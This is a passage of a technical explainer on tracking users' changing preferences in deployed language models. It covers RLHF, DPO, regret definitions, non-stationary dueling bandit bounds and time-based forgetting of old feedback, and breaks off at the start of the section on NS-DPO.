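# Adapting deployed language models to changing user preferences

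## What does it mean to adapt a deployed language model to changing preferences?

Developers usually train a large language model on human judgements of its answers before releasing it. After release (deployment), people may use the model for months, and what they want from it can change. Adapting a deployed model means revising how it answers as their reactions come in. In their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count change over time among three core challenges of alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human intentions. They argue that once a system deals with people repeatedly, developers can no longer treat its objective as fixed at training time.

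Suppose a user sends an assistant 100 requests. She wants detailed answers, with background and caveats, for the first 50, and only two or three sentences from request 51 on. She does not announce the change, and her questions stay much the same. A good assistant would give detailed answers up to request 50 and short ones soon afterwards. It could hardly switch at request 51 itself, because the first sign of the change is her reaction to an answer that is already too long. *PREFER* (2026), a test of personalised review summaries, shows this delay in simulation. When a simulated user's interest drifted from one aspect of the reviews to another, both methods tested lagged behind, and one recovered less well than the other.

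### One round, and what stays hidden

A round is one cycle of request, response, feedback and possible update. In round $t$:

1. The user sends a request $x_t$, which includes the earlier conversation and whatever else the system places in the model's input.
2. The model draws a response $y_t$ from its policy $\pi_t(\cdot \mid x_t)$, the rule that assigns a probability to every possible response.
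3. The user reacts, with a rating, an edit, a complaint, a new question or silence.
4. The system may revise itself, which gives the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ for the next round.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) describe live conversation as a sequence in which the model answers based on the history so far, the user sends the next message, and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are then changed. In *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe a system that shows two answers per round and has the user pick one. They score each round by the average quality of the two answers, because a real person has to read both, and use these scores to compute regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy.

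The system never records the user's actual satisfaction. Researchers write it as a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how well response $y$ serves request $x$. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which adapts a model to one user while leaving its weights frozen, treats this reward as the user's own judgement, which neither the model nor any outside program can read. The system also gets no reaction to the answers it did not give. If the user complains about a long answer, that does not prove she would have liked a short one. This limitation is called bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns the payout only of the slot machine he played.

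The moment of change is also hidden from the model. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) represents each user with a state $u_t$, a list of current preferences that stays constant until a life event alters some of them. The model receives the conversations but never the state. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion but, after becoming a chief executive, prefers direct frameworks and doesn't say so. The benchmark asks which of five answers suits the user now, and where a preference has changed, one wrong option matches the old one. All 25 models tested picked the outdated option more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. That score is low partly by design, since the benchmark keeps only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation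 history, but models still favoured old preferences under a looser filter. When the researchers added a single sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 points. Those models could evidently use the new preference once it was stated, but failed to infer it from the event.

### What counts as feedback

The most direct evidence of a user's preferences is an explicit comparison, in which the user chooses between, for example, a long answer and a short one. A rating, such as a thumbs-down or a score out of five, applies to only one answer and does not show how to improve it. An edit is more informative, because a user who deletes three paragraphs out of four has in effect produced the answer she wanted and ranked it above the original. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) classes edits as corrective feedback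 and cites as an example PRELUDE, a framework that infers a writer's hidden preferences from her changes to generated text.

Most people rarely do any of this, but they do send follow-up messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses a scheme from earlier work to sort these messages by whether the user praises the answer, rephrases the request, points out a problem, points out a problem and adds a correction, or asks for missing information. "Too long, give me two sentences" is a complaint with a correction. "And how does that work in Belgium?" is probably just the next question. *UPSHIFT* assumes that when users intervene, the next response satisfies them better on average. It allows for exceptions, since a model can misunderstand the complaint, a follow-up may only advance the task, and the user's goal may have changed.

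A user's behaviour can also signal her preferences, such as whether she copies an answer, keeps it, deletes it or asks for another. *DMA* (2025) describes a system that answers from retrieved documents and turns copying, regenerating and thumbs up or down into training targets for ranking those documents. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) records the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 crowd workers over 1,336 questions. These signals raised the accuracy of a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people prefer, from 55% to 64%. However, few people chat with an assistant while a webcam tracks their eyes.

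For all of these signals, a system has to determine whether the feedback applies to one user or to everyone. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. The addition helps a model serve that user but is misleading about pasta recipes in general, so the researchers used a second language model to screen out feedback that should not apply to everyone asking the same question. Similarly, a system that writes the demand for short answers into a policy shared by all users satisfies the user who made it but may serve the others worse.

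### From comparisons to a policy

To learn from comparisons, a system needs some assumption about how choices relate to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which runs from 0 to 1. If two answers have equal rewards, the user picks each half the time. If the detailed answer's reward is 2 points higher, she picks it with probability 0.88, so even a user whose preferences are stable chooses the other answer about once in eight rounds. Adding the same amount to every reward for a given request doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only the differences in reward between answers.

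Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they used it to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. Forty contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's own outputs, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that the preferences were those of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves. They also note that they could repeat the ranking and reinforcement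 learning steps with fresh data, although most of their ranking data came from the earlier models trained only by imitation.

The last step maximises reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the policy before this step. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for text resembling its training data, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

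This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards reward. If the reference model gives detailed and short answers equal chances and detail is worth 2 points more, then with $\beta = 1$ the odds become about 7 to 1 for detail, and with $\beta = 4$ only about 1.6 to 1. The penalty matters again when the user changes her mind. Take a reference model that already favours detail by 9 to 1, and let brevity now be worth 2 points more. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy still leans slightly towards detail, even though it has the new reward exactly right.

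Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by turning the equation round, so that the reward appears in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

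$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly.

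### Why a changed preference looks like noise

The DPO loss has no term for when a comparison was made. Rafailov and colleagues assume a static dataset of comparisons that all come from one underlying reward, and the same assumption underlies the reward-model step of RLHF.

Suppose the user compares a detailed and a short answer in each of her 100 rounds, with a gap of 2 points in favour of detail before the switch and 2 points in favour of brevity after it. On average she picks detail about 44 times in the first 50 rounds and 6 times in the last 50. A single Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the whole record gives a gap of zero, which would fit someone who has no preference about length and chooses at random. The fit is worse in practice after 60 rounds, when it still favours detail by about 1.1 points although she has chosen brevity in roughly nine of the last ten. It keeps favouring detail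 until the hundredth round.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that under the standard methods, changes in preference over time "appear as label noise". These methods can treat contradictory choices only as inconsistency on the person's part. DPO's weighting can make the problem worse. Once a policy has begun to favour short answers, the pairs it ranks "wrongly" are the old ones in which the detailed answer won, and DPO gives those pairs the largest corrections.

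Their remedy starts by letting the reward depend on time, $r(x,y,t)$, which gives a dynamic Bradley-Terry model. Training can then give older comparisons less weight. It is hard to decide how much less, because some contradictory choices are noise. A user with a stable 2-point preference for detail will occasionally pick the short answer, so one such choice is weak evidence of a change, but three in a row would happen by chance only about once in 600 tries. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls separating stable signal from passing noise the key challenge for systems that learn continuously.

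### Who or what has changed

Changes like the one in this example seem common enough to matter. For HorizonBench, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and asked each to name an upcoming experience and six preferences it might affect. Of the 470 events that took place or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% were accompanied by a change of at least three points on a seven-point scale in two to five of the six preferences. This figure does not estimate how often preferences change in general, because participants picked preferences they thought likely to change, and some of the change is probably ordinary variation in how people fill in scales.

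A population can change while every individual in it stays the same. If $w_t(u)$ is the share of requests that come from user $u$ at time $t$, the comparisons that a developer collects follow

$$P_t(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u w_t(u)\, \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,u) - r(x,y_2,u)\big).$$

When people who want quick answers on their phones begin to outnumber the early enthusiasts, the weights $w_t$ change and the pooled preference drifts towards brevity, even though no individual's preferences have changed. Son and colleagues list a changing audience as one source of drift, alongside new information and social influence. The appropriate response differs from the single-user case, because making the shared policy terse will follow the new majority and disappoint the enthusiasts, whereas separate policies would serve both. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic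 Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, define this personalised problem using a reward that takes the user as an input. They say the main difficulty is that most individuals give too little feedback to learn from.

Some apparent changes in preference are differences in context. The user may, for years, want detailed answers at her desk and brief ones on the train. A fixed reward describes her preferences as long as the request $x$ includes where she is. If the system has no record of her location, her preferences seem to reverse constantly, and a learner that adapts to each reversal will tend to lag behind. The switch at request 51 is ambiguous in the same way. She may have permanently tired of long answers, possibly because the assistant gave her 50 of them, in which case the model helped cause the change. Or she may have started a new commute and will want detailed answers again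 on Saturday.

### When the update happens, and where it goes

A developer can respond to drift offline by collecting dated comparisons, retraining with emphasis on the most recent ones, and releasing a fixed model. Son and colleagues work in this setting. The approach suits preferences that change slowly across a population. It would do little for a user whose 100 requests all come within two weeks, because the model would reflect her new preference only after the next release, if at all.

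The alternative is to update the model during use. In their analysis of the RLHF pipeline, Li and colleagues explain that only the final policy matters in a training stage, so the system may show people poor answers if doing so helps it learn. In deployment, every answer has to serve the user as well as yield information. Their guarantee for this stage assumes a fixed reward, so it covers learning an unknown preference but not tracking one that changes.

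An update can be stored in the model's weights, as in the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. This takes up no room in the prompt but may overwrite earlier abilities, a failure usually called catastrophic forgetting (Chen, Sun and colleagues, *Beyond Static Models*, 2026). An update can also be stored in a written memory, such as a note that this user likes short answers, which the system adds to the prompt. It can act at decoding, when the model picks each token, by raising the probability of tokens that lead towards the preferred kind of answer. Or it can be stored in a small component that chooses among several models or blends their outputs. *FrankenReport* (2026) applies a similar idea to successive drafts of a report. It uses the choices of ten simulated users with different tastes for brevity and informativeness to learn when to stop drafting, without changing the language model.

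## How well can any learner follow preferences that move?

When preferences stay fixed, one policy is best throughout, and regret is the reward a system loses by not following it. When preferences change, researchers can measure regret against the best single choice for the whole period, the best choice in each round, or something in between. The same answers can score well by one of these standards and poorly by another.

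### Four definitions of regret

Write $r_t(y)$ for the reward of response $y$ in round $t$, leaving the request out of the notation, and $y_t$ for the response that the system gave. Static regret uses the best single choice in hindsight, and dynamic regret uses the best choice in each round:

$$R^{\text{static}}_T = \max_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y_t), \qquad R^{\text{dynamic}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{y} r_t(y) - r_t(y_t)\Big).$$

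*Non-Stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) credits dynamic regret to a 2003 paper by Zinkevich and notes that static regret is the special case where the comparison never changes.

Suppose the user wants detailed answers for the first 50 of 100 requests and short ones for the rest, and each answer earns 1 point if it has the length she wants and 0 otherwise. A model that always gives detailed answers earns 50 points, as does one that always gives short answers. Each has a static regret of 0, because no fixed choice does better, and a dynamic regret of 50, because a system with perfect information would have earned 100. A model that needs 5 requests to detect the change earns 95 points, so its dynamic regret is 5 and its static regret is −45. Static regret is negative whenever a system outscores every fixed choice, which is not hard when every fixed choice is wrong half the time.

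Tracking regret lies between the two. It allows the comparison sequence a limited number of changes, so that it consists of at most $S$ constant stretches:

$$R^{\text{track}}_T(S) = \max_{\substack{u_1,\dots,u_T \\ \text{at most } S-1 \text{ changes}}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(u_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y_t).$$

With $S = 1$ this is static regret, and with $S = T$ it is dynamic regret. Our user changes her mind once, so $S = 2$ already gives the dynamic figures of 50 and 5. Another paper with nearly the same title, *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025), calls this quantity switching regret and shows when a guarantee for one kind of regret implies a guarantee for another.

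These three definitions take each round's rewards as given, whatever the system did earlier. That makes sense if preferences change obliviously, on a course fixed in advance. If they change adaptively, in response to the system, the definitions leave out how the user would have reacted to different treatment, as *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) points out. Policy regret puts this back by letting the reward depend on the whole history of responses:

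$$R^{\text{policy}}_T = \max_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y,\dots,y) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

Policy regret can be much larger than static or dynamic regret. Suppose a detailed answer is worth 1 point and a short one 0.8, but reading a detailed answer tires the user and takes 0.5 points off the next answer. Over 100 rounds, a model that always gives detailed answers earns 1 point in the first round and 0.5 in each of the other 99, or 50.5 in all. Because the user is already tired in those later rounds, a short answer in any of them would have earned only 0.3. Both static and dynamic regret are therefore 0. A model that had given short answers from the start would have earned 80, so the policy regret is 29.5.

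*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) introduced policy regret and proved upper bounds on it for several bandit algorithms. Such bounds are possible if the user's reaction depends only on the last few responses. The system can then give the same kind of answer for a block of rounds longer than the user's memory, so that most of the block shows how she reacts to consistent treatment. Learning from blocks is slower, which makes the bound somewhat worse. If her memory has no limit, no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in every case. For example, a user might give up on the assistant for good if its first answer has the wrong length, and a system that has to guess that length will lose nearly all the possible reward half the time.

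### What is possible when preferences stay fixed

For a user whose preferences never change, the usual guarantee is regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average loss per round halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) proves such a bound for online RLHF, in which the system collects new comparisons as it learns. The method is optimistic, meaning it favours responses it has little evidence about because they might turn out to be good. The proof assumes that reward is a fixed linear function of $d$ features.

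Li and colleagues analyze the RLHF pipeline and obtain the same dependence on $T$ in deployment, with regret of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$. Their reward model processes each comparison once and then discards it. Each update uses the newest comparison and a running summary of how much the system has learned in each direction of the feature space, so storage does not grow with the number of rounds. For each request, the system rules out responses that are clearly worse than some alternative, then shows the two remaining responses whose difference is most uncertain. The regret bound assumes a fixed linear reward, known features and Bradley-Terry choices.

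The coefficient $\kappa$ reflects how little a lopsided comparison reveals: when a user nearly always picks one answer, her choice reveals almost nothing about how much better it is. When rewards differ by at most $g$, $\kappa$ can reach $2 + e^{g} + e^{-g}$, which is about 9.5 for $g = 2$ and about 22,000 for $g = 10$. Li and colleagues took their features from the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so $d$ was 4,096 in their experiments. With $g = 2$, no system can lose more than $2T$, and if one ignores constants and logarithms, the bound falls below that limit only after about 40 million rounds. A service with many users could reach that number, but one person could not. The estimator worked well on far less data. In a training test with 6,400 selected comparisons, it predicted 70.4% of held-out preferences, against 69.8% for a method that refits to all stored data, and took less than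 a third of the time.

At least part of the exponential constant comes from the algorithms themselves. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) show that existing optimistic methods tend to gather comparisons that don't reduce the most important uncertainties, and that their regret can grow in proportion to $T$ for an exponentially long time. For a finite set of options and fixed preferences, Li and Yan's algorithm has regret of order $T^{(b+1)/(b+2)}$, where $b > 0$ is a setting that trades reward against departure from the data. With $b = 1$ this is $T^{2/3}$, which grows faster than $\sqrt{T}$, but the bound depends only polynomially on the other quantities.

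Other results show that regret grows much more slowly, at order $\log T$, when the score includes the KL penalty. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) counts only the top-ranked response and shows that a greedy system's total regret then stays below a constant however long it runs. The system samples answers from its current policy, records which one is preferred, refits the reward to all comparisons so far, and deploys the policy that is best under the new estimate, with no bonus for exploring. In the earlier example of an even reference model, $\beta = 1$ and a 2-point preference for detail, the ideal policy favours detail by 7.4 to 1. If the system estimates the gap at 1.9, its odds are 6.7 to 1. It incurs a small loss on the penalised score but none on Kang's measure, because it still ranks the two answers correctly.

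Greedy updates suffice here because the KL penalty keeps some probability on every answer that the reference model might give, so the system continues to compare alternatives without added exploration. A wrong top choice also fits the comparisons measurably worse, and the probability that it remains the top choice falls exponentially with the amount of data, so the sum of those probabilities is finite.

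The proof needs four assumptions:

- Choices follow a fixed logistic rule, which for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model.
- Requests come independently from one unchanging distribution.
- The true reward belongs to a well-behaved (compact) set of candidates that the learner considers.
- The best response beats every other by some minimum margin.

The margin requirement is awkward for text because changing one word of the best answer usually gives an answer that is almost as good. Kang replies that developers can often treat imperceptible differences as ties. A constant can also be very large. In the two-answer example with only two candidate rewards (detail better by 2 or brevity better by 2), Kang's formula gives about 23 million points. A sensible learner would settle that question within a few comparisons, so the formula is very loose, and "constant" describes only long-run behavior.

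Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, extend the fast rates beyond the KL penalty to a broad class of penalties. They prove that greedy sampling has regret of order $(\log T)^2$, multiplied by $d^4$ and other factors. Their model allows cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But it requires that preferences stay fixed and that the available answers cover all directions of the feature space.

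All of these guarantees depend on old comparisons remaining valid. Kang's learner refits to every comparison since round 1. Our user's pooled comparisons favour detail until about round 100, so the learner will put the wrong answer first for nearly all of the last 50 rounds.

### Why change needs a limit

Now suppose the user tosses a coin before each request to decide which length she wants. Her past behaviour doesn't help predict the next toss, so any system earns half a point per round on average, while the best choice in each round earns a full point. Dynamic regret therefore averages $T/2$ for every learner, even one with unlimited data and computing power. Static regret is small here, because every fixed choice is also right only about half the time.

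Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, reach the same conclusion by letting an opponent set the preferences against whatever the system shows. Proving a better result requires restricting how much preferences can move. Researchers can limit the number of stretches $S$ during which preferences stay constant, or set a variation budget $V$ that limits the total distance they move. If a user switches from preferring detail to preferring brevity in one jump, $S$ is small. If she makes the same change in small steps over several months, $S$ is very large but $V$ is no larger.

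### Tracking a winner through comparisons

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, extended the standard dueling bandit with $K$ options to preferences that change. In each round the learner shows two options, $a_t$ and $b_t$, and sees only which one wins. Let $P_t(a,b)$ be the probability that $a$ beats $b$ in round $t$, and $j_t$ the option used for comparison. Dynamic regret is then

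$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P_t(j_t,a_t) + P_t(j_t,b_t) - 1}{2}.$$

This measures lost chances of winning rather than lost reward points, and it cannot exceed one half per round. Our user picks the right length with probability 0.88, so the loss is 0.38 in a round that shows her two answers of the wrong length and 0.19 in a round that shows one of each. A system that showed two detailed answers in every round would have a total loss of 19 over the last 50 rounds.

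The algorithm runs two copies of a standard bandit method, one for each position on the screen. Each copy keeps a weight for every option, chooses in proportion to the weights most of the time and at random otherwise, and raises the weight of an option that wins. A win counts for more if the option had a low chance of appearing, which corrects for rounds when it wasn't shown. To handle change, Saha and Gupta add a small share of the total weight to every option in every round. Without this addition, a long run of wins for detailed answers would push the weight of short answers so low that they might need an equally long run of wins to recover. *Online Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses a similar method, fixed-share Hedge, to choose training data for a language model. There too, the regret per round tends to zero as long as the best strategy switches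 rarely enough.

With fixed preferences, this kind of learner has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. If time is split into $S$ equal stretches and the learner starts afresh in each, its total regret is of order $S\sqrt{KT/S} = \sqrt{SKT}$. Saha and Gupta prove this rate up to logarithmic factors.

When preferences drift gradually, a learner can divide time into blocks of $\Delta$ rounds and learn one fixed choice per block. Longer blocks reduce the regret from learning, which is about $T\sqrt{K/\Delta}$ in total, but can increase the regret from drift within blocks, which is at most about $\Delta V$. Here $V$ is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any choice probability. The two terms are equal when $\Delta = (T\sqrt{K}/V)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then of order $(VKT^2)^{1/3}$. For our user, $V$ is 0.76, all of it from the change at request 51.

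With $K = 10$ response styles and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, four stretches give a bound of about 630. A variation budget of 1 gives 1,000, with blocks of 1,000 rounds. With $S = 1{,}000$ the bound is 10,000, which is uninformative because regret can never exceed 5,000. Even the figure for four stretches is useful only for comparing rates, because the theorem also contains a factor $\log(KT/\delta)$, where $\delta$ sets the allowed chance of failure. With $\delta = 0.05$ this factor multiplies 630 by more than 14, which takes that bound past 5,000 too. For the running example, with two lengths, two stretches and 100 rounds, the bound without that factor is 20, while ignoring the change altogether gives a regret of 19.

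A better algorithm could improve these rates only by constants and logarithms. Saha and Gupta construct cases in which each stretch has a new, randomly chosen winner with a slight edge over its rivals, and show that every learner has regret of at least order $\sqrt{SKT}$ on some of them. A similar construction gives a matching lower bound in terms of $V$. In their simulations, where win probabilities follow random walks, regret grew as predicted. However, an older algorithm with only a static guarantee came close to theirs on dynamic regret, so such tests do little to distinguish between the methods.

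### When nobody knows how much change is coming

Saha and Gupta's algorithm must be given $S$ in advance to reach $\sqrt{SKT}$, because $S$ determines how fast the weights should move. Without $S$, the bound becomes $S\sqrt{KT}$, about 1,260 in the example with four stretches. This is a serious limitation because developers don't know how many times a user will change her mind.

Kleine Buening and Saha remove it for preferences that always have a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. Their algorithm, ANACONDA, keeps a list of good options and drops one when another has beaten it by a clear total margin over some run of rounds. A dropped option may later become the best, but the feedback would not reveal this because the system no longer shows that option. ANACONDA therefore schedules replays of all the options at random times, with long replays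 rarer than short ones. When the list is empty, the algorithm treats this as a change in preferences and starts over. The proof shows that, with high probability, it starts over only after the winner has changed. A deployed assistant that used these replays would occasionally give a satisfied user the kind of answer she has already rejected.

The resulting regret is of order $K\sqrt{ST}$ times $\log^3 T$, where $S$ now counts only the stretches between changes of winner. In one of Kleine Buening and Saha's examples, the best option always beats its two rivals 55% of the time, while the rivals swap places in every round. Preferences change $T-1$ times, but the winner never does. They present this narrower count as an advance over earlier work, although Saha and Gupta's theorem already holds against any comparison sequence with $S$ stretches. ANACONDA's clear advantage is that it adapts to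 an unknown $S$. However, its bound is weaker when there are many options, because $K$ is now outside the square root. With ten options and four stretches, the bound is 2,000, which is worse than Saha and Gupta's bound for unknown $S$. It is smaller than theirs only when $S$ exceeds $K$.

Some changes of winner also hardly matter, such as when two nearly equal options trade places for a day. Kleine Buening and Saha exclude these cases by counting a shift as significant only once every option, including the best compromise, has built up substantial regret over some run of rounds. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, ask whether a learner's regret can depend on these shifts alone when the learner does not know how many there are.

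In general, no learner can guarantee low regret, even when no significant shift occurs. Suk and Agarwal's counterexample has three options, which can be thought of as long, medium and short answers. In each round, a coin toss decides whether long always beats short or short always beats long. Medium is almost tied with both, so showing it every time adds almost no regret, and no significant shift ever occurs. But averaged over the coin tosses, each option in any pair wins half the time. The learner sees the same data whether medium or long is the safe option, so it cannot find out which to show. Suk and Agarwal prove that for any algorithm, some case in this family leads to regret of at least $T/8$. This does not contradict the bound for ANACONDA, because the winner changes in about half of all rounds.

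The example depends on an odd pattern in which medium nearly ties with two options that are extremely far apart. Two conditions together rule out such patterns. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of the two margins. The stochastic triangle inequality requires that A's margin over C be no more than the sum of those margins. Neither condition alone is sufficient, but when both hold, Suk and Agarwal give an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{SKT}$, up to logarithms. Here $S$ counts only the stretches between significant shifts, and the learner does not know it.

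The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions, because two answers that nearly tie with a third must have nearly equal rewards. Significant shifts are therefore trackable for one user who follows that model. They may not be for a policy shared by many users, because pooled preferences can lack a Condorcet winner even when each user follows Bradley-Terry perfectly. For example, if a third of users rank detailed answers first, short ones second and tables last, a third rank short first, tables second and detailed last, and a third rank tables first, detailed second and short last, then two thirds prefer detailed to short, two thirds prefer short to tables, and two thirds prefer tables to detailed.

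### Ranking by average wins

The Borda criterion avoids this difficulty. It scores each option by its average chance of beating an opponent drawn at random, and a highest score always exists. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) gives an algorithm with dynamic Borda regret of order $(SKT^2)^{1/3}$, where $S$ again counts only the stretches between significant changes. The algorithm doesn't need to know $S$ or assume that preferences are transitive, and a matching lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible.

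That rate is slower than the one for Condorcet winners. To estimate an average over all opponents, the system has to keep showing all of them, including bad ones, whereas a search for the Condorcet winner can concentrate on the strongest few. The two criteria can also select different options. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time and B always beats C, A is the Condorcet winner but B has the higher Borda score. Choosing between the criteria is partly a value judgment for the developer, since A would win any direct vote and B's higher score comes from how badly C does against it.

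| Result | Preferences assumed | Needs $S$ in advance | Rate | With $K=10$, $T=10{,}000$, $S=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gupta | Condorcet winner | yes | $\sqrt{SKT}$ | 630 |
| Saha and Gupta | Condorcet winner | no | $S\sqrt{KT}$ | 1,260 |
| Kleine Buening and Saha | Condorcet winner | no | $K\sqrt{ST}$ | 2,000 |
| Suk and Agarwal, 2023 | both transitivity conditions | no | $\sqrt{SKT}$ | 630 |
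| Suk and Agarwal, 2024 | none (Borda score) | no | $(SKT^2)^{1/3}$ | 1,590 |

The figures omit constants and logarithms, and the last row measures a different kind of loss. In the two results by Suk and Agarwal, $S$ counts only significant shifts, so it can be much smaller for the same user.

### From ten options to a language model

A language model chooses among more possible texts than any of these bounds could accommodate, so $K$ cannot be the number of responses. It could be the number of styles or prompts a developer has prepared. Even then, the dueling-bandit results do not account for the request, although the best length may differ between a recipe and a legal question. Saha and Gupta list varying requests and delayed feedback as open problems. The guarantees for online RLHF cover varying requests and very large sets of responses, but they assume that the reward function does not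 change.

Recent work has begun to close this gap. Guarantees exist for NS-DPO, the time-weighted method of Son and colleagues, and for EvoDPO, a method for repeated updates. In recommendation, *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) uses a language model to help a bandit algorithm follow users whose interests change over time, and proves a bound on its dynamic regret. One term of the bound multiplies the total movement of preferences by a parameter $H$. The other is proportional to $T$ and has a factor $1/\sqrt{H}$, so it shrinks as $H$ grows. Choosing $H$ therefore involves the same compromise as choosing the block length, between too little data and stale data. However, the feedback concerns recommended items, not text that the model wrote.

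For systems that adapt through their context, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) separates the question of which comparator to use from the question of which items in the context should still influence the system. Dynamic regret is a natural answer to the first question. The second has much less theory behind it, because most proofs assume that all the examples come from one coherent task, whereas a real context is finite, ordered, partly out of date and sometimes contradictory.

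## Which past feedback should the learner forget?

A learner can follow a change in preferences only if recent feedback counts for more than old feedback. The simplest methods forget feedback by age, using a sliding window, a restart or a discount. None of these distinguishes a lasting change in preferences from a slip or a different kind of request when a user makes a surprising choice, but some newer methods try to.

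### Forgetting by date

A sliding window fits the reward to the latest $w$ comparisons and ignores the rest. For the user whose 2-point preference switches from detail to brevity after round 50, weighting all comparisons equally means the estimate doesn't switch until about round 100. With a window of 21 rounds, it switches after round 61, when 11 of the 21 comparisons are new. With a window of 3, it switches after only two new comparisons, but it also favors the wrong style about 4% of the time while her preference is stable, because at least two of her last three choices sometimes go against her preference.

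A restart throws away everything recorded so far. It can follow an alarm, as in ANACONDA, or a fixed schedule. With a fixed schedule, the result depends partly on when the user's preferences happen to change. Restarts every 25 rounds would clear the record just before request 51. If the user had changed her mind at request 64 instead, the 13 old choices in that block would have outweighed the 12 new ones until the next restart.

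Exponential discounting keeps every comparison but multiplies its weight by $\gamma < 1$ each round. With $\gamma = 0.937$, a comparison loses half its weight in just under 11 rounds, so the estimate switches to brevity after about 11 new comparisons, as it does with the window of 21. While preferences are stable, the discounted estimate is less noisy than the window's and about as precise as one from 30 equally weighted comparisons. However, it takes longer to finish adapting. After 21 new rounds, the window contains only new choices and on average gives the full 2-point preference for brevity. The discounted estimate gives 0.8 points, because the old choices still carry a quarter of the weight.

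### A discounted version of DPO

NS-DPO (non-stationary DPO) applies this discount to language model training. Son and colleagues write their dynamic Bradley-Terry model as

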